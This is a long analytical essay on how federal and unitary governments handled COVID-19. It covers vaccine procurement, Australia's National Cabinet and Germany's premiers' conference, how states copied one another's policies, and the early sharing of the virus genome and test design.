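Critics compared the EU's results with Britain's. The UK ordered the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in July 2020, and the European Commission signed its contract in November. By the end of March 2021, the UK had given about three times as many vaccine doses per person as the EU. The European Court of Auditors later confirmed that the EU had started buying later than the UK and the United States.

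Joint purchasing explains only part of the gap. The UK also approved the Pfizer vaccine 19 days before the EU, though EU law would have allowed any member state to approve it early for emergency use. AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses to the EU than planned. By the summer of 2021, the EU had largely caught up.

The Commission did get a good price. A leaked list showed that it paid €12 (about $14.70) for a Pfizer dose, while the United States paid $19.50. On 200 million doses, that saved about €800 million. But the EU's economy produced about €37 billion a day in 2020. If restrictions reduced output by 3%, they cost €1.1 billion a day, more than the whole saving. It is unclear how much the bargaining over price delayed the contract, but the Commission should have been willing to pay more for earlier delivery.

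### Federalism or a federal decision?

The case against federalism is that 50 governments with their own budgets will compete for scarce goods, because each answers only to its own voters. A unitary state avoids that bidding but can still buy badly. England's health department bought protective equipment centrally, yet the country still had serious shortages in the spring of 2020. The department later wrote off £8.7 billion of the £12.1 billion it had spent in the first year, partly because prices had fallen and partly because much of the equipment was unsuitable.

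Other federations also avoided a bidding war like the American one. Rozell and Wilcox (2020), in *Federalism in a Time of Plague*, judge that Australia, Canada and Germany did well in the first months, with fairly uniform policies, while the United States suffered from poor cooperation between governments. They compare the whole response rather than purchasing alone. But a federation can buy supplies centrally, as Canada's federal government did when it bought protective equipment in bulk for the provinces.

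The American government had the authority to do the same. Ben Brunjes, a public policy scholar whom Maloney quotes, said that FEMA could have told the states to stop buying and distributed the supplies itself, but was choosing not to. The European Commission had much weaker powers over health, yet it bought vaccines for 27 countries. Federalism made the bidding possible, but the evidence suggests that it happened mainly because the national government declined to use its legal authority, which could have prevented much of it.

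There was still a good reason to let states buy for themselves. Federal officials placed no large mask orders until 21 March, so a federal monopoly would have left the country with even fewer masks. Harvard Public Health's *How, and when, federalism is good for public health* calls the states "a second line of defense", and here they were also a second set of buyers. It would be better for the national government to buy early and divide supplies by need, while letting states add orders to its contracts and buy separately if it failed to act.

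That would require the states and the stockpile to work together more closely than they did in 2020. Government Executive (2024) reported that GAO still wanted HHS to improve this coordination. The main guide to the stockpile dated from 2014 and did not reflect which agency now ran it.

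## Did councils of national and regional leaders keep federations together?

Councils of national and regional leaders helped governments within Australia and within Germany act together in the first months of the pandemic, when every government feared that its hospitals would collapse. The councils worked less well once outbreaks and political interests differed between regions. In April 2021, Germany's parliament passed national restrictions instead of relying on the council. Neither council had legal power over its members, so each could achieve only what its members were willing to do in their own jurisdictions.

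### Two councils without legal power

Political scientists call these standing meetings intergovernmental councils. Australia set up a new one, the National Cabinet, on 13 March 2020, when the country had about 200 known cases. It replaced the Council of Australian Governments, which usually met twice a year. *The National Cabinet and COVID-19* (Padula 2021) quotes Daniel Andrews, the premier of Victoria, who remembered the old council for "Lots of important discussions, very little action".

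Germany used an existing council, in which the premiers of its 16 states (Länder) have met since 1948. The chancellor normally joins them twice a year. During the pandemic, Chancellor Angela Merkel sometimes met them weekly, according to *Crisis management in federal states* (Schnabel, Freiburghaus and Hegele, 2022).

| | Australia's National Cabinet | Germany's conference of the chancellor and premiers |
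|---|---|---|
| Members | Prime minister, six state premiers, two territory chief ministers | Chancellor and 16 state premiers |
| Chair | Always the prime minister | The chancellor convened the pandemic meetings; the premiers' own chair rotates yearly |
| Decisions | Leaders sought consensus but did not require it | Leaders sought consensus; a state could attach a dissenting note |
| Legal force | None; each government carried out decisions in its own way | None; each state had to issue its own rules |
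| Staff | Federal departments | The chancellor's and premiers' offices |
| Scientific advice | A standing committee of chief health officers | The national public health institute and invited scientists; no permanent expert council until December 2021 |
| Openness | Confidential proceedings; leaders announced the results | Closed meetings; published resolutions |

Schnabel (2023), in *Managing Intergovernmental Relations in Federal Systems*, warns that national governments tend to dominate councils of national and regional leaders, and recommends a rotating chair, an independent secretariat and frequent, regular meetings. Neither Australia's council nor Germany's had an independent secretariat. Australia's prime minister chaired every meeting, and Merkel's office circulated the draft resolutions. But the states ran the hospitals, police and contact tracing, so neither national leader could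 do much without them.

### Australia's first weeks

The federal government first agreed to pay half of the states' extra health costs. Two days later, at its first meeting, the National Cabinet restricted large gatherings and told everyone arriving from abroad to isolate for two weeks.

Cases were soon doubling every three to four days. Andrews, from the Labor Party, and Gladys Berejiklian, the Liberal premier of New South Wales, thought the council was moving too slowly. On 22 March Andrews announced that Victoria would shut down non-essential activity within 48 hours, and Berejiklian planned something similar. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, brought the next meeting forward to that evening, and the leaders agreed to close restaurants, gyms and other venues nationwide.

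The council could not bind its members, which helped. If a majority could have held Victoria and New South Wales to a slower timetable, the closures would probably have come later. Something similar happened in Germany on the same weekend. Bavaria announced its own stay-at-home rules on 20 March, and two days later Merkel and the premiers agreed to limit most public gatherings nationwide to two people.

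The National Cabinet took its medical advice from a committee of the chief health officers of every state and territory, chaired by the federal chief medical officer. An adviser to the Northern Territory's chief minister said that this gave every leader the same information, so they were not deciding on "personal biases". But the committee's members also advised their own governments. Victoria closed its schools early on the advice of its own chief health officer, although the committee had not recommended it.

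New cases fell from 464 a day in late March to about 10 a day one month later. Padula also cites academics who doubt that the new council made much difference, since the old council could have met more often, by telephone and with experts present. They are probably right that the shared danger mattered more than the council's design, but Morrison still saved time by abandoning a slow routine.

### Borders, schools and vaccines

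Tasmania closed its border to most other Australians in March 2020, and several other states followed. Morrison's government wanted them to reopen to help tourism. It pressed Labor-run Queensland and Western Australia hardest, although Liberal-run South Australia and Tasmania had similar policies. It also joined a High Court case against Western Australia's border closure, then withdrew. The court upheld the closure in November.

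The leaders also disagreed about schools. In April the federal education minister warned independent schools that they could lose funding if they stayed shut. According to Open Forum's *Won't be fooled again*, the committee of chief health officers never recommended widespread school closures, but states moved to remote learning. By September, Morrison had conceded that the council had "agreed to disagree" on some matters.

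Hotel quarantine shows that the council could spread an idea but could not ensure that states carried it out well. Andrews suggested in March 2020 that returning travellers should isolate in hotels, and the National Cabinet adopted the plan, with each state running its own programme. Failures in Victoria's programme led to a second wave and a 112-day lockdown. The federal government said Victoria had turned down its offer of soldiers to supervise the hotels, while critics blamed the federal government for poor planning in care homes for older people, where most of the deaths occurred.

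Relations worsened in 2021. The federal government had not secured enough vaccine doses, and other states showed little sympathy when people in Sydney called for extra doses during the city's Delta outbreak. In July the leaders agreed on a plan to reopen as vaccination rose, but not all of them followed it. Western Australia kept its border largely closed until March 2022.

### Secrecy and the national inquiry

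Morrison had classed the National Cabinet as a committee of the federal cabinet, which exempted its records from freedom of information law. Rex Patrick, an independent senator, challenged this before a tribunal and won in August 2021. The Conversation's *Nowhere to hide* explains that the tribunal did not accept that the council was a cabinet just because it was called one. Its members answered to nine parliaments rather than one, the prime minister did not appoint them, and the federal cabinet could not overrule their decisions. The government introduced a bill to restore the exemption, but parliament never passed it.

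Secrecy probably helped leaders speak frankly and change their minds. It also kept the public from seeing why neighbouring states with the same advisers chose different rules. There were good local reasons for some of those differences, but leaders did not always state them.

In 2024, the independent inquiry behind the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report* concluded that Australia's National Cabinet played a significant part in a broadly successful response, but that trust between the leaders eroded and their attempt to agree on reopening failed. The leaders relied mainly on selected public health advice, which the inquiry thought appropriate at first but too narrow once they also had to weigh education, mental health and jobs. They also announced a joint effort to gather evidence for changing the quarantine rules, but that effort never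 took place.

The inquiry recommended keeping a national cabinet or a similar body for future pandemics, with agreed responsibilities and set triggers for activating it. Pearls and Irritations' *COVID 19 Response Inquiry Report* points out that the inquiry's terms of reference kept it from examining what the states did on their own. The inquiry therefore could not fully assess many of the decisions that divided the council.

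InDaily Queensland's *Lost trust challenge for next pandemic* (2024) reports the inquiry's warning that Australians may not accept the same measures again. One response is the Australian Centre for Disease Control, which became a standalone agency on 1 January 2026. The law requires it to publish its advice, according to the agency's *Legislation and transparency*. People could then see when a government departed from the advice, though the agency cannot make states follow it.

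### German bargaining in autumn 2020

Within ten days in March 2020, the German states closed schools, bars and most shops under common guidelines. Kuhn and Morlino compared legal acts, political decisions and press coverage in Germany and Italy from March to August. They found fewer legal and political tensions in Germany, although it was more decentralized.

Schnabel and colleagues coded the resolutions of the premiers' conference and found that the share committing governments to specific measures rose from about one in seven in 2019 to more than half in 2020. These figures do not show whether the states kept their commitments.

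On 14 October 2020 Merkel and the premiers met as infections rose again. Merkel wanted tougher measures than most premiers would accept and warned afterwards that the agreed measures were not enough. Two weeks later they agreed to close restaurants, theatres and gyms from 2 November, while schools and shops stayed open. By then daily cases had more than tripled. The partial closure slowed the growth in cases but did not reverse it, and the leaders did not close schools and most shops until 16 December. About 60,000 people in Germany died of COVID-19 from November to February, compared with about 10,000 in all the months before.

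A state that wanted stricter rules could have imposed them alone, as Bavaria had in March. Few did so in October, partly because infections were still low in much of the country. Waiting for a joint decision was also politically safer for a premier than closing restaurants first and facing their owners alone. The case for a single centre rests on this same spillover problem, and the council did not solve it until the danger was obvious to nearly everyone.

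### The Easter shutdown and the emergency brake

On 3 March 2021 the leaders agreed to reopen gradually, with an "emergency brake". If a district's weekly total of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row, its state was supposed to restore restrictions. Infections soon passed that level in many places, but several states applied the brake late or found ways around it.

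The leaders met again on 22 March and, after bargaining until past two in the morning, announced that almost everything would close for five days over Easter, including the Thursday and most of the Saturday, which are normally working days. They had not settled whether employers would have to pay wages for those days or how food suppliers would cope. Merkel withdrew the plan on 24 March and said the mistake was hers alone. The leaders corrected this error in less than two days, much faster than the weak restrictions of October. The flaws in a plan for specific dates were easy to see, and the plan was easy to drop. Tougher restrictions were harder to adopt because their disadvantages were immediate and their benefits less visible.

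In a television interview a few days later, Merkel said she would have to think about how to deal with the pandemic "federally in a uniform way", as The Japan Times (2021) reported. Parliament then turned the emergency brake into a federal law, which took effect on 23 April. If a district exceeded the threshold on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the restrictions applied from Friday without any decision by its state. A household could meet only one other person, and people had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., with exceptions such as work. Restrictions ended after the rate stayed below 100 for five working days, and the law expired on 30 June.

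The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021) explains that the judges upheld the contact limits and curfews as serious but proportionate intrusions, partly because the measures were brief and applied only where infections were high. The court also upheld the law's school closures, according to DW's *Federal COVID measures were legal* (2021).

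The judges confirmed that the constitution allows the federal parliament to legislate on infectious diseases. Parliament could therefore have passed such a law in 2020, so governing through the conference was a political choice. The court reviewed whether parliament's assumptions were reasonable but did not assess whether the law had worked. Reported infections peaked around 26 April, three days after the law took effect. Since people usually test positive several days after infection, the spread of the virus had probably begun to slow before the law took effect, helped by vaccination, warmer weather and restrictions that some states had already imposed.

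### Local health offices and laboratories

Germany's decentralized system had a clearer advantage in testing. Christian Drosten's laboratory in Berlin published a test method in January 2020, and university, hospital and private laboratories across the country could start using it without waiting for a national one. By late March, German laboratories were running about 350,000 tests a week, or 50,000 a day, while the UK was struggling to reach 10,000 a day. Drosten argued that early testing explained much of Germany's low death rate among known cases, because laboratories were finding mild infections that other countries missed.

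Germany had about 400 local health offices that traced contacts, so it did not have to build a tracing service from scratch, as England did. By the end of June 2020, Germany had about 9,000 COVID-19 deaths and the UK had more than 40,000. Testing and tracing explain only part of the difference, because Germany also had more intensive care beds, and many of its first patients were fairly young people who had caught the virus on skiing holidays.

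The health offices performed less well in the second wave. In May 2020 the leaders had set a warning level of 50 weekly infections per 100,000 people, roughly what the offices thought they could trace. By the end of October the national rate was about twice that, and Merkel said the source of three-quarters of infections was unknown. Many offices still sent data by fax or used software that could not exchange files with neighbouring offices. In September the federal government had promised €4 billion for staff and technology, but hiring took time.

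The Bundestag, Germany's national parliament, set up a commission in July 2025 to draw lessons from the pandemic. It has 14 members of parliament and 14 experts and is due to report by mid-2027. Unlike a parliamentary committee of investigation, it can't compel witnesses to testify.

### When do such councils work?

Schnabel and Hegele (2021) compared how Australia, Canada, Germany and Switzerland introduced and eased restrictions and bought medical supplies. They found that strong councils did not lead to closer coordination, and that governments worked together more when they shared legal responsibility, when the problem was pressing, and when there was money or equipment to divide.

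Switzerland had a well-established council of cantonal governments, but it played little part in the pandemic response. It published eight resolutions and press releases in 2020, half as many as the year before, and by agreement left most of the work to the council of cantonal health ministers. Schnabel and colleagues suggest this is because Swiss voters elect cantonal ministers directly, so no one in a canton's government outranks them. A German premier, by contrast, appoints the state's ministers and can decide on health, schools and business together.

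In Canada, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau spoke regularly with the provincial premiers, but the provinces set their own restrictions. One of their most concrete agreements came in July 2020, when the federal government promised more than C$19 billion for needs such as testing, protective equipment and childcare.

In *What Determines the Responses of Multi-Level States to Crises?*, Kleider and Toubeau (2026) extended their earlier work on 13 countries by looking for conditions that were present whenever governments coordinated. At the height of the outbreak, governments coordinated only where regions had formal ways to take part in national decisions, such as councils or an upper house of parliament. But some countries with such institutions centralized instead. Larger outbreaks made both responses more likely, so a severe shared threat does not by itself favour coordination over centralization.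 Ideological disagreement between national and regional governing parties about restrictions led governments to act separately.

The two studies together suggest that a council helps but is not enough to keep a federation together. Australia's leaders were almost evenly split between the two main parties, and the first to revolt against Morrison's timetable were one premier from each. In Germany, the two most prominent premiers in the spring of 2021, Armin Laschet and Markus Söder, belonged to Merkel's conservative bloc but were competing to succeed her, and being on the same side did not make them easier to coordinate as an election approached.

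Federal money made it easier for states to cooperate. Australia's A$130 billion wage subsidy let premiers close businesses without leaving workers unpaid, and states complained when outbreaks continued after federal support had ended. During Germany's closures in November 2020, the federal government paid affected businesses up to 75% of their revenue from November 2019. These payments worked somewhat like the matching grants that economists recommend when one state's actions affect others. The risk is that a state will keep restrictions too long if the federal government pays for them.

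The size of a council may also matter. Among n leaders, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might have to settle a disagreement, which is 36 pairs for Australia's nine leaders and 136 for Germany's 17. Leaders can reduce this burden by bargaining in blocs, as German premiers often did, but a larger council still needs more preparation.

The emergency brake suggests that leaders can limit bargaining by agreeing on a threshold while infections are low and nobody knows which region will cross it first. A threshold works better if restrictions follow automatically. The German states had agreed on almost exactly the emergency brake's rule in March 2021, but several did not follow it until it became law.

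### Australia and New Zealand

New Zealand had no such council because it had no states to coordinate. Its cabinet closed the border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020, a day before Australia did, and began a national lockdown stricter than Australia's on 25 March. By the end of 2020, New Zealand had 25 COVID-19 deaths, or 5 per million people, compared with 909 in Australia, or about 35 per million.

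About 820 of the Australian deaths were in Victoria. The rest of the country had about 89 deaths among 19 million people, or 5 per million, the same rate as New Zealand. The difference between the two countries therefore came mainly from Victoria's outbreak. Other states' border restrictions probably helped contain it, which favours letting states act alone, although the inquiry criticized how inconsistently and harshly they applied those restrictions.

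A unitary government could also isolate one region. When the virus returned to Auckland in August 2020, New Zealand's ministers kept tighter restrictions there than elsewhere without having to persuade a regional premier, and police controlled the roads out of the city.

The WHO estimated that both countries, one a federation whose leaders argued in public and the other a unitary state with one cabinet, had fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021. Most of their COVID-19 deaths came in 2022, after they had vaccinated most adults and reopened. Their geography and early border closures may have mattered more than how they divided authority, which would fit the weak link between federalism and deaths in international studies.

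## Did states and regions learn from one another?

In the spring of 2020, states and regions copied one another's restrictions within days, usually before anyone could tell which ones worked. Better evidence became available over the following months, but American states still divided along party lines. Most governments seem to have learned more from their own outbreaks than from other governments' results.

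### What a laboratory of governments needs

James Bryce, a British scholar of American government, wrote in 1888 that a small state's mistakes "are not serious, for they are soon corrected", and that other states benefit from its experience. The Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis later compared the states to laboratories. *COVID and Federalism* (Moffit and Lamb 2022), an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes Bryce and argues that the pandemic showed the advantages of federalism.

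To learn from one another, states have to try different policies and measure the results in the same way. They also need time to see the results before they decide, and leaders who will copy a political opponent's success.

Moffit and Lamb compare age-adjusted COVID-19 death rates in the four largest states. California had 256 deaths per 100,000 people, Florida 265, New York 346 and Texas 390. California and New York followed federal guidance more closely than Florida and Texas did, so each approach had one state with a low death rate and one with a high rate. A governor could not have learned much from these figures, because many New Yorkers died in the first weeks, before doctors knew how to treat the disease, while most deaths in Texas came later.

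The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Implications of the Variety in State Response to COVID-19* describes wide variation among the states but little real experimentation. Governors chose different policies for their own reasons, and nobody planned a comparison.

### Who copied whom in March 2020?

Four American states had announced school closures by 12 March 2020, and 39 had by 16 March, according to dates in *Pandemic Politics* (Adolph, Amano and colleagues, 2020). Test results lag infections by days, so the governors who followed could not have seen what the first closures achieved.

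Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to others policy diffusion. In spring 2020, Charles Shipan and Craig Volden wrote in Good Authority that the early American response looked more like imitation and harmful competition, such as the bidding for medical supplies, than learning. When infections double every few days, copying a cautious neighbour may be better than waiting for data, but governments can copy a premature reopening just as quickly.

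The table shows how researchers try to tell these processes apart.

| Process | What a government does | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Adopts what worked elsewhere | Policies spread from places with better results |
| Imitation | Copies others without checking results | Policies spread from neighbours or similar places, whatever their results |
| Competition | Tries not to lose business or supplies | Governments respond most to their economic rivals |
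| Party alignment | Follows its own party's leaders | Governments of one party act alike, even far apart |
| Coordination | Agrees on a policy with others | Joint plans and matching dates |

Governments may also act at the same time because they have all seen the same news. Adolph and colleagues allowed for this in their study of when the 50 governors announced five kinds of restriction, from limits on gatherings to stay-at-home orders, between 26 February and 23 March. For each day, they estimated how likely governors who had not yet acted were to do so. They let that likelihood rise or fall for the whole country at once, then looked for differences between states.

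The governor's party mattered most to how soon a state acted. On any given day, a Republican governor was about half as likely as a Democrat to announce a new restriction, and Republicans acted two days later on average. A state with four confirmed cases acted less than half a day later than one with 426. A state acted about a day later if none of its neighbours had adopted a measure than if half of them had, but the evidence for this was weak. At the growth rates of the time, a two-day delay could have raised the peak number of cases by 17% to 59%.

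The party gap remained when Adolph and colleagues controlled for each state's vote for Donald Trump in 2016. Kentucky's 2019 election also helps separate the effect of governors from that of voters. A Democrat narrowly won the governorship that November although Republicans won every other statewide race, and Courtemanche, Garuccio and colleagues (2021), in *Chance elections, social distancing restrictions, and KENTUCKY’s early COVID-19 experience*, treat that result as close to chance. Kentucky closed bars and restaurants ten days after its first confirmed case, while neighbouring Tennessee, under a Republican governor, took 17 days.

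The model used by Adolph and colleagues may understate imitation, because if every governor copied the first few states at once, the copying would appear as a national trend. *Following the Science?*, which studied only stay-at-home orders, found that the timing of other governors' decisions mattered most. Most states issued these orders after closing schools, so governors had more examples to follow. Internationally, *Contagious COVID-19 Policies* (Mistur, Givens and Matisoff, 2021) found that countries also tended to copy their neighbours, their political peers and countries that shared their language.

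### Coordination among governors

Governors can also adopt similar policies by agreeing on them. *Pandemic Policymaking in Presidential Federations* (Bennouna, Giraudy and colleagues, 2021) compared state restrictions in the United States, Mexico and Brazil. Political factors explained the differences between states better than the outbreak, the population or the economy did. In the United States and Mexico, some governors coordinated while under pressure from presidents and national party leaders, and their states' policies became more alike. In Brazil there was little coordination, and state policies reflected local politics and diffusion.

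In April 2020, seven northeastern states formed a group to plan their reopening, and three west coast states formed another. Nine of the ten governors were Democrats. *Not far enough* reports that eight Mexican states suspended classes and asked people to stay at home before the national distancing campaign began, while others waited for federal guidance. Coordination lets governments share what they know, but it also makes their policies more alike, so they can learn less by comparing results.

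By late April 2020 governors had much more information than in March, and they used some of it. In *The Pandemic Policy U-Turn*, Adolph, Amano and colleagues found that states where deaths had recently fallen more were quicker to ease restrictions, and found no evidence that economic conditions affected the timing. But states with a Republican governor and a majority of Trump voters began easing about two weeks before Democratic-led states in otherwise similar circumstances. The gap had been two days in March, though the later figure also includes the influence of voters. If governors had mainly been learning from each other, the gap should have narrowed as evidence accumulated.

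### Spillovers and the cost of acting separately

States also affected each other's results, which made it harder to see what any one policy had achieved. In *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used location data from more than 20 million phones to track movement in 2,502 American counties from 1 March to 18 April 2020. They measured connections between counties by earlier travel and by friendships among 220 million Facebook users.

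Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how movement changed in places that issued stay-at-home orders with how it changed over the same days in places that did not. In simplified form, their equation is

Y = aD + bG + cS + controls

Here Y is movement in a county, and D shows whether the county had an order. G is the share of the county's travel connections that were with counties under an order, and S is the same share for its Facebook connections. The controls account for the weather, lasting differences between counties and daily changes across the country.

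People in a state visited 13% fewer places if all other states issued orders, on top of any effect of their own state's order. Orders in 36% of the states it was connected to had as much effect as its own. Zhao, Holtz and Aral (2021), in *Interdependent program evaluation*, also controlled for cases, deaths and unemployment, and estimated that a state's own order reduced movement by 3% to 4% and orders in all other states reduced it by another 8% to 14%. Travel from counties still under an order to nearby counties in states that had reopened rose by 12% to 16%.

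Suppose two identical states each want to reduce movement by T. One state chooses strictness p, at a cost of c per unit, and the other chooses q. If s is the strength of the spillover, the first state's total loss is

cp + (T − p − sq)²

The first term is the cost of its restrictions and the second is the penalty for missing its target. If the states decide separately, each falls short of its target by c/2. If they decide together, they consider the benefit to both, so each falls short by c/(2(1 + s)), which is half as much when s = 1.

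Holtz and colleagues used a similar model in which states could have different targets. They scored the states' total utility by combining the burden of restrictions with success in meeting the targets. With spillovers as large as those they had measured, this score was up to 69% lower when states acted separately than when they coordinated. Brown, in *The cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, reports this as a possible 69% loss of total welfare, but the figure is the upper end of a model's results and can't be converted into deaths or dollars. The coordinated result also assumes a planner who sets the best policy for every state, which no real government could be sure of doing.

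The movement estimates are better evidence than the 69%, though they measure where people went rather than how many became infected. They also show how states could draw the wrong conclusion from one another. If 49 states issue orders, people in the fiftieth will also stay home more. Its governor may see infections fall and decide that orders are unnecessary, even though the other states' orders caused part of the fall.

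Other states may also bear some of the risk of an experiment. When Georgia reopened early, in late April 2020, visits to Georgia from other states rose by 13%, according to Brown. Bryce's claim that a small state's mistakes are not serious does not hold for an infectious disease.

### Which states did best?

*Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky and colleagues, 2023) compared COVID-19 death rates across American states, adjusting for age and for conditions such as diabetes that make the disease more dangerous. From January 2020 to July 2022, the adjusted rate ranged from 147 deaths per 100,000 people in Hawaii to 581 in Arizona.

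The adjustment greatly changed some states' results. West Virginia had the highest unadjusted death rate, at 575, but its adjusted rate was 322, below the national figure of 372. Utah's rose from 219 to 467. A governor who copied Utah's policies because of its low death toll would have mistaken the effect of a young and healthy population for the effect of those policies.

Death rates were higher in states with more poverty and more people without health insurance. A poverty rate one standard deviation (2.6 percentage points) higher was associated with a 23% higher death rate. Death rates were lower where people had more schooling, better health care and more trust in each other. As in the comparison of countries, the separate effects of these factors are unclear. Governors also could not have raised their states' income or schooling to match another state's during the pandemic.

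Vaccination was easier for states to copy. If the link between vaccination and fewer deaths is causal, Alabama would have had about 35% fewer COVID-19 deaths with Vermont's vaccination record (uncertainty range 1% to 61%). States that used more restrictions had fewer infections, but not significantly fewer deaths.

The governor's party had no significant link with death rates either, and five of the ten states with the lowest adjusted rates had Republican governors. But states where more people voted for Trump in 2020 had higher death rates. Over two and a half years, residents' behavior, including whether they got vaccinated, probably mattered more than a governor's two-day delay in March 2020.

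### Veneto and Lombardy

After Italy's first known COVID-19 death, in February 2020, the region of Veneto tested most of the 3,300 people in the town of Vo' and found that over 40% of those infected had no symptoms. It then tested many contacts of known patients and cared for more people at home. Neighbouring Lombardy tested mainly people with serious symptoms and relied more on hospitals, where the virus spread among patients and staff.

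Angelici, Berta and colleagues report fewer than 20,000 cases in Veneto in the first wave and about 80,000 in Lombardy. Lombardy has twice as many people, so its case rate was about twice as high. By the end of May, Lombardy had about 16,000 deaths and Veneto about 1,900, so Lombardy's death rate was roughly four times as high.

Angelici and colleagues use Veneto as an example of a region finding a good policy that others can adopt. Lombardy and other regions began copying parts of its approach only in late March, about a month after the outbreak began. By then Lombardy's hospitals were overwhelmed, and it had too few laboratories to expand testing quickly. The League led both Lombardy and Veneto, so party rivalry does not explain the delay.

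Testing may also explain only part of the gap in deaths, because the virus had probably been spreading unnoticed for longer in Lombardy than in Veneto. From October 2020 to January 2021, Veneto had more deaths per person than Lombardy. Veneto's methods had worked when there were few cases to trace, but they did not protect it from a large second wave.

### How long did useful learning take?

Phone data showed within days whether people were staying at home, but the effect on infections took weeks to appear. *Creatures of the state?* cites research on Texas in which case growth slowed markedly two and a half weeks after the first counties issued stay-at-home orders. The statewide order took effect on 2 April, ten days after Dallas County's, so the governor acted before that result was visible. The statewide order added little benefit, perhaps because the largest counties had already acted.

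Careful comparisons took months. Holtz and colleagues used data ending on 18 April 2020, and their paper appeared at the end of July. Feyman, Bor and colleagues reported in *Effectiveness of COVID-19 shelter-in-place orders varied by state*, published on 31 December 2020, that such orders had reduced movement by 12 percentage points on average, with effects across states ranging from a fall of 35 points to a rise of 11. By then most governors had stopped using them. According to *A year of living distantly*, 41 states had stay-at-home orders in April 2020 and four had them in July.

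It therefore took about three to five weeks to learn a rough lesson and three to nine months to learn a reliable one. In many places the first wave peaked within a month of the first restrictions, so even rough lessons mostly came too late for it, though they could still have helped in later waves.

Schools are the best example of later learning. Denmark reopened its primary schools on 15 April 2020, and infections did not surge. Other European countries followed over the next weeks. When Germany, France and England closed restaurants again that November, they kept their schools open. By then their governments had the results of school reopenings in several countries, and parents and employers also wanted schools open.

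Masks are a less encouraging example. A mask rule costs much less than closing businesses, but *Associations between governor political affiliation and COVID-19 cases and deaths* cites research in which the governor's party was the best predictor of whether a state adopted one. North Dakota's Republican governor ordered masks in November 2020, when the state's hospitals were full, seven months after New York did.

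Republican-led states had lower death rates than Democratic-led ones early in the pandemic, but *A descriptive investigation of the impact of statewide distribution policies* notes that this had reversed by the summer of 2020. Many of the Republican-led states had been able to watch New York's outbreak for months before their own. Some of the reversal happened because the virus reached new places, and doctors everywhere had better treatments by then. Even so, about 280,000 Americans died of COVID-19 from November 2020 to February 2021, more than twice as many as in the spring of 2020.

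Governors did copy policies from the other party when they were cheap and popular. Ohio's Republican governor announced a lottery for vaccinated residents on 12 May 2021, and within about two weeks the Democratic governors of New York, Oregon, Colorado and California had also announced prizes. Researchers who later studied 19 states with such lotteries found no clear increase in vaccination.

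## How did scientists coordinate without a central authority?

Scientists coordinated mainly by publishing their work immediately so that anyone could build on it. This was enough to produce a test and a vaccine design within days of the first public genome of the virus. It failed for drug trials, because hundreds of teams each enrolled too few patients to find out whether a treatment worked. British officials avoided much of this problem by steering hospitals towards a few large trials. Governments also paid for most of the work that turned vaccine designs into doses.

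### How the genome became public

A virus's genome is its complete genetic code, about 30,000 letters long for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Laboratories that have the genome can design a test or a vaccine without a sample of the virus.

Several Chinese laboratories had most of the genome before anyone published it. On 28 December 2019 Lili Ren's team at a state institute in Beijing sent a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, the public archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Mueller reports in *Before the coronavirus pandemic, overlooked clues from Chinese scientists* that NIH asked for technical corrections three days later and never got an answer. GenBank's software deleted the submission on 16 January. The archive's routine review covered technical details but not danger to public health, so the sequence got no priority over other submissions.

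Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced the virus by 2 January. Shi told Quammen, in *How Virologists in China Worked to Warn the World About COVID-19*, that she held the sequence back to check it because the first published SARS genome had contained mistakes. The National Health Commission's ban also prohibited her from publishing it.

Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai received a patient's sample on 3 January and sequenced the virus's genome in less than 40 hours. In TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out*, Zhang describes submitting the genome to GenBank on 5 January and warning health officials that the virus resembled SARS. On 11 January, Zhang was on a plane about to take off when his collaborator Edward Holmes, at the University of Sydney, phoned and asked to publish the genome. Zhang thought for a minute and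 agreed. Powell's *Sydney Uni's Edward Holmes made the critical move as Covid hit* reports that Holmes posted it on virological.org, a discussion site for virus researchers, 52 minutes after receiving the file. Accounts date the post to either 10 or 11 January because it was shortly after midnight in Britain and still 10 January in the Americas.

Three state institutions published their own sequences the next day, according to an Associated Press investigation, *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). The ban had lasted only until one laboratory broke it, and would have been easier to enforce if only one national laboratory had been able to sequence the virus. But Zhang took a personal risk. ABC News' *Toxic* reports that China's top health official ordered his laboratory closed, although Zhang told TIME in 2020 that there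 had been no prolonged closure.

### A test and a vaccine design within days

The table shows what each step after the sample reached Shanghai depended on.

| Date in 2020 | Step | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Zhang's team completes the genome | A sample from a Wuhan hospital and fast sequencing machines |
| 10 or 11 January | Holmes posts it | Zhang's consent and a website open to everyone |
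| 13 January | A Berlin team sends the WHO a test protocol | Older virus sequences in GenBank and partner laboratories |
| 13 January | Moderna and NIH settle their vaccine's sequence | The new genome and earlier coronavirus research |
| 7 February | Moderna completes the first batch for a trial | Money from an international vaccine fund |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | A trial led by NIH |

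The Berlin team, from Christian Drosten's laboratory, started work on a test before the genome was public. Corman, Landt and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) by real-time RT-PCR*, explain that they had seen social media reports of a SARS-like virus. They downloaded the 729 related sequences that GenBank held on 1 January, removed duplicates and artificial sequences, and designed tests for stretches of genetic code that the remaining 375 shared. When Holmes posted the genome, they chose the three tests that matched it best.

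Corman and colleagues had no sample of the new virus, so they checked their tests with the old SARS virus and synthetic genetic material. Laboratories in the Netherlands, Britain and Hong Kong helped them try the tests on 297 samples from patients with other respiratory infections. Four samples gave weak signals at first, but none did when the laboratories repeated the test. They credit an "informal network of laboratories" for completing the check in about a week, when it can take regulators months. The network also relied on public institutions, including an EU-funded virus archive that supplied control material to other laboratories.

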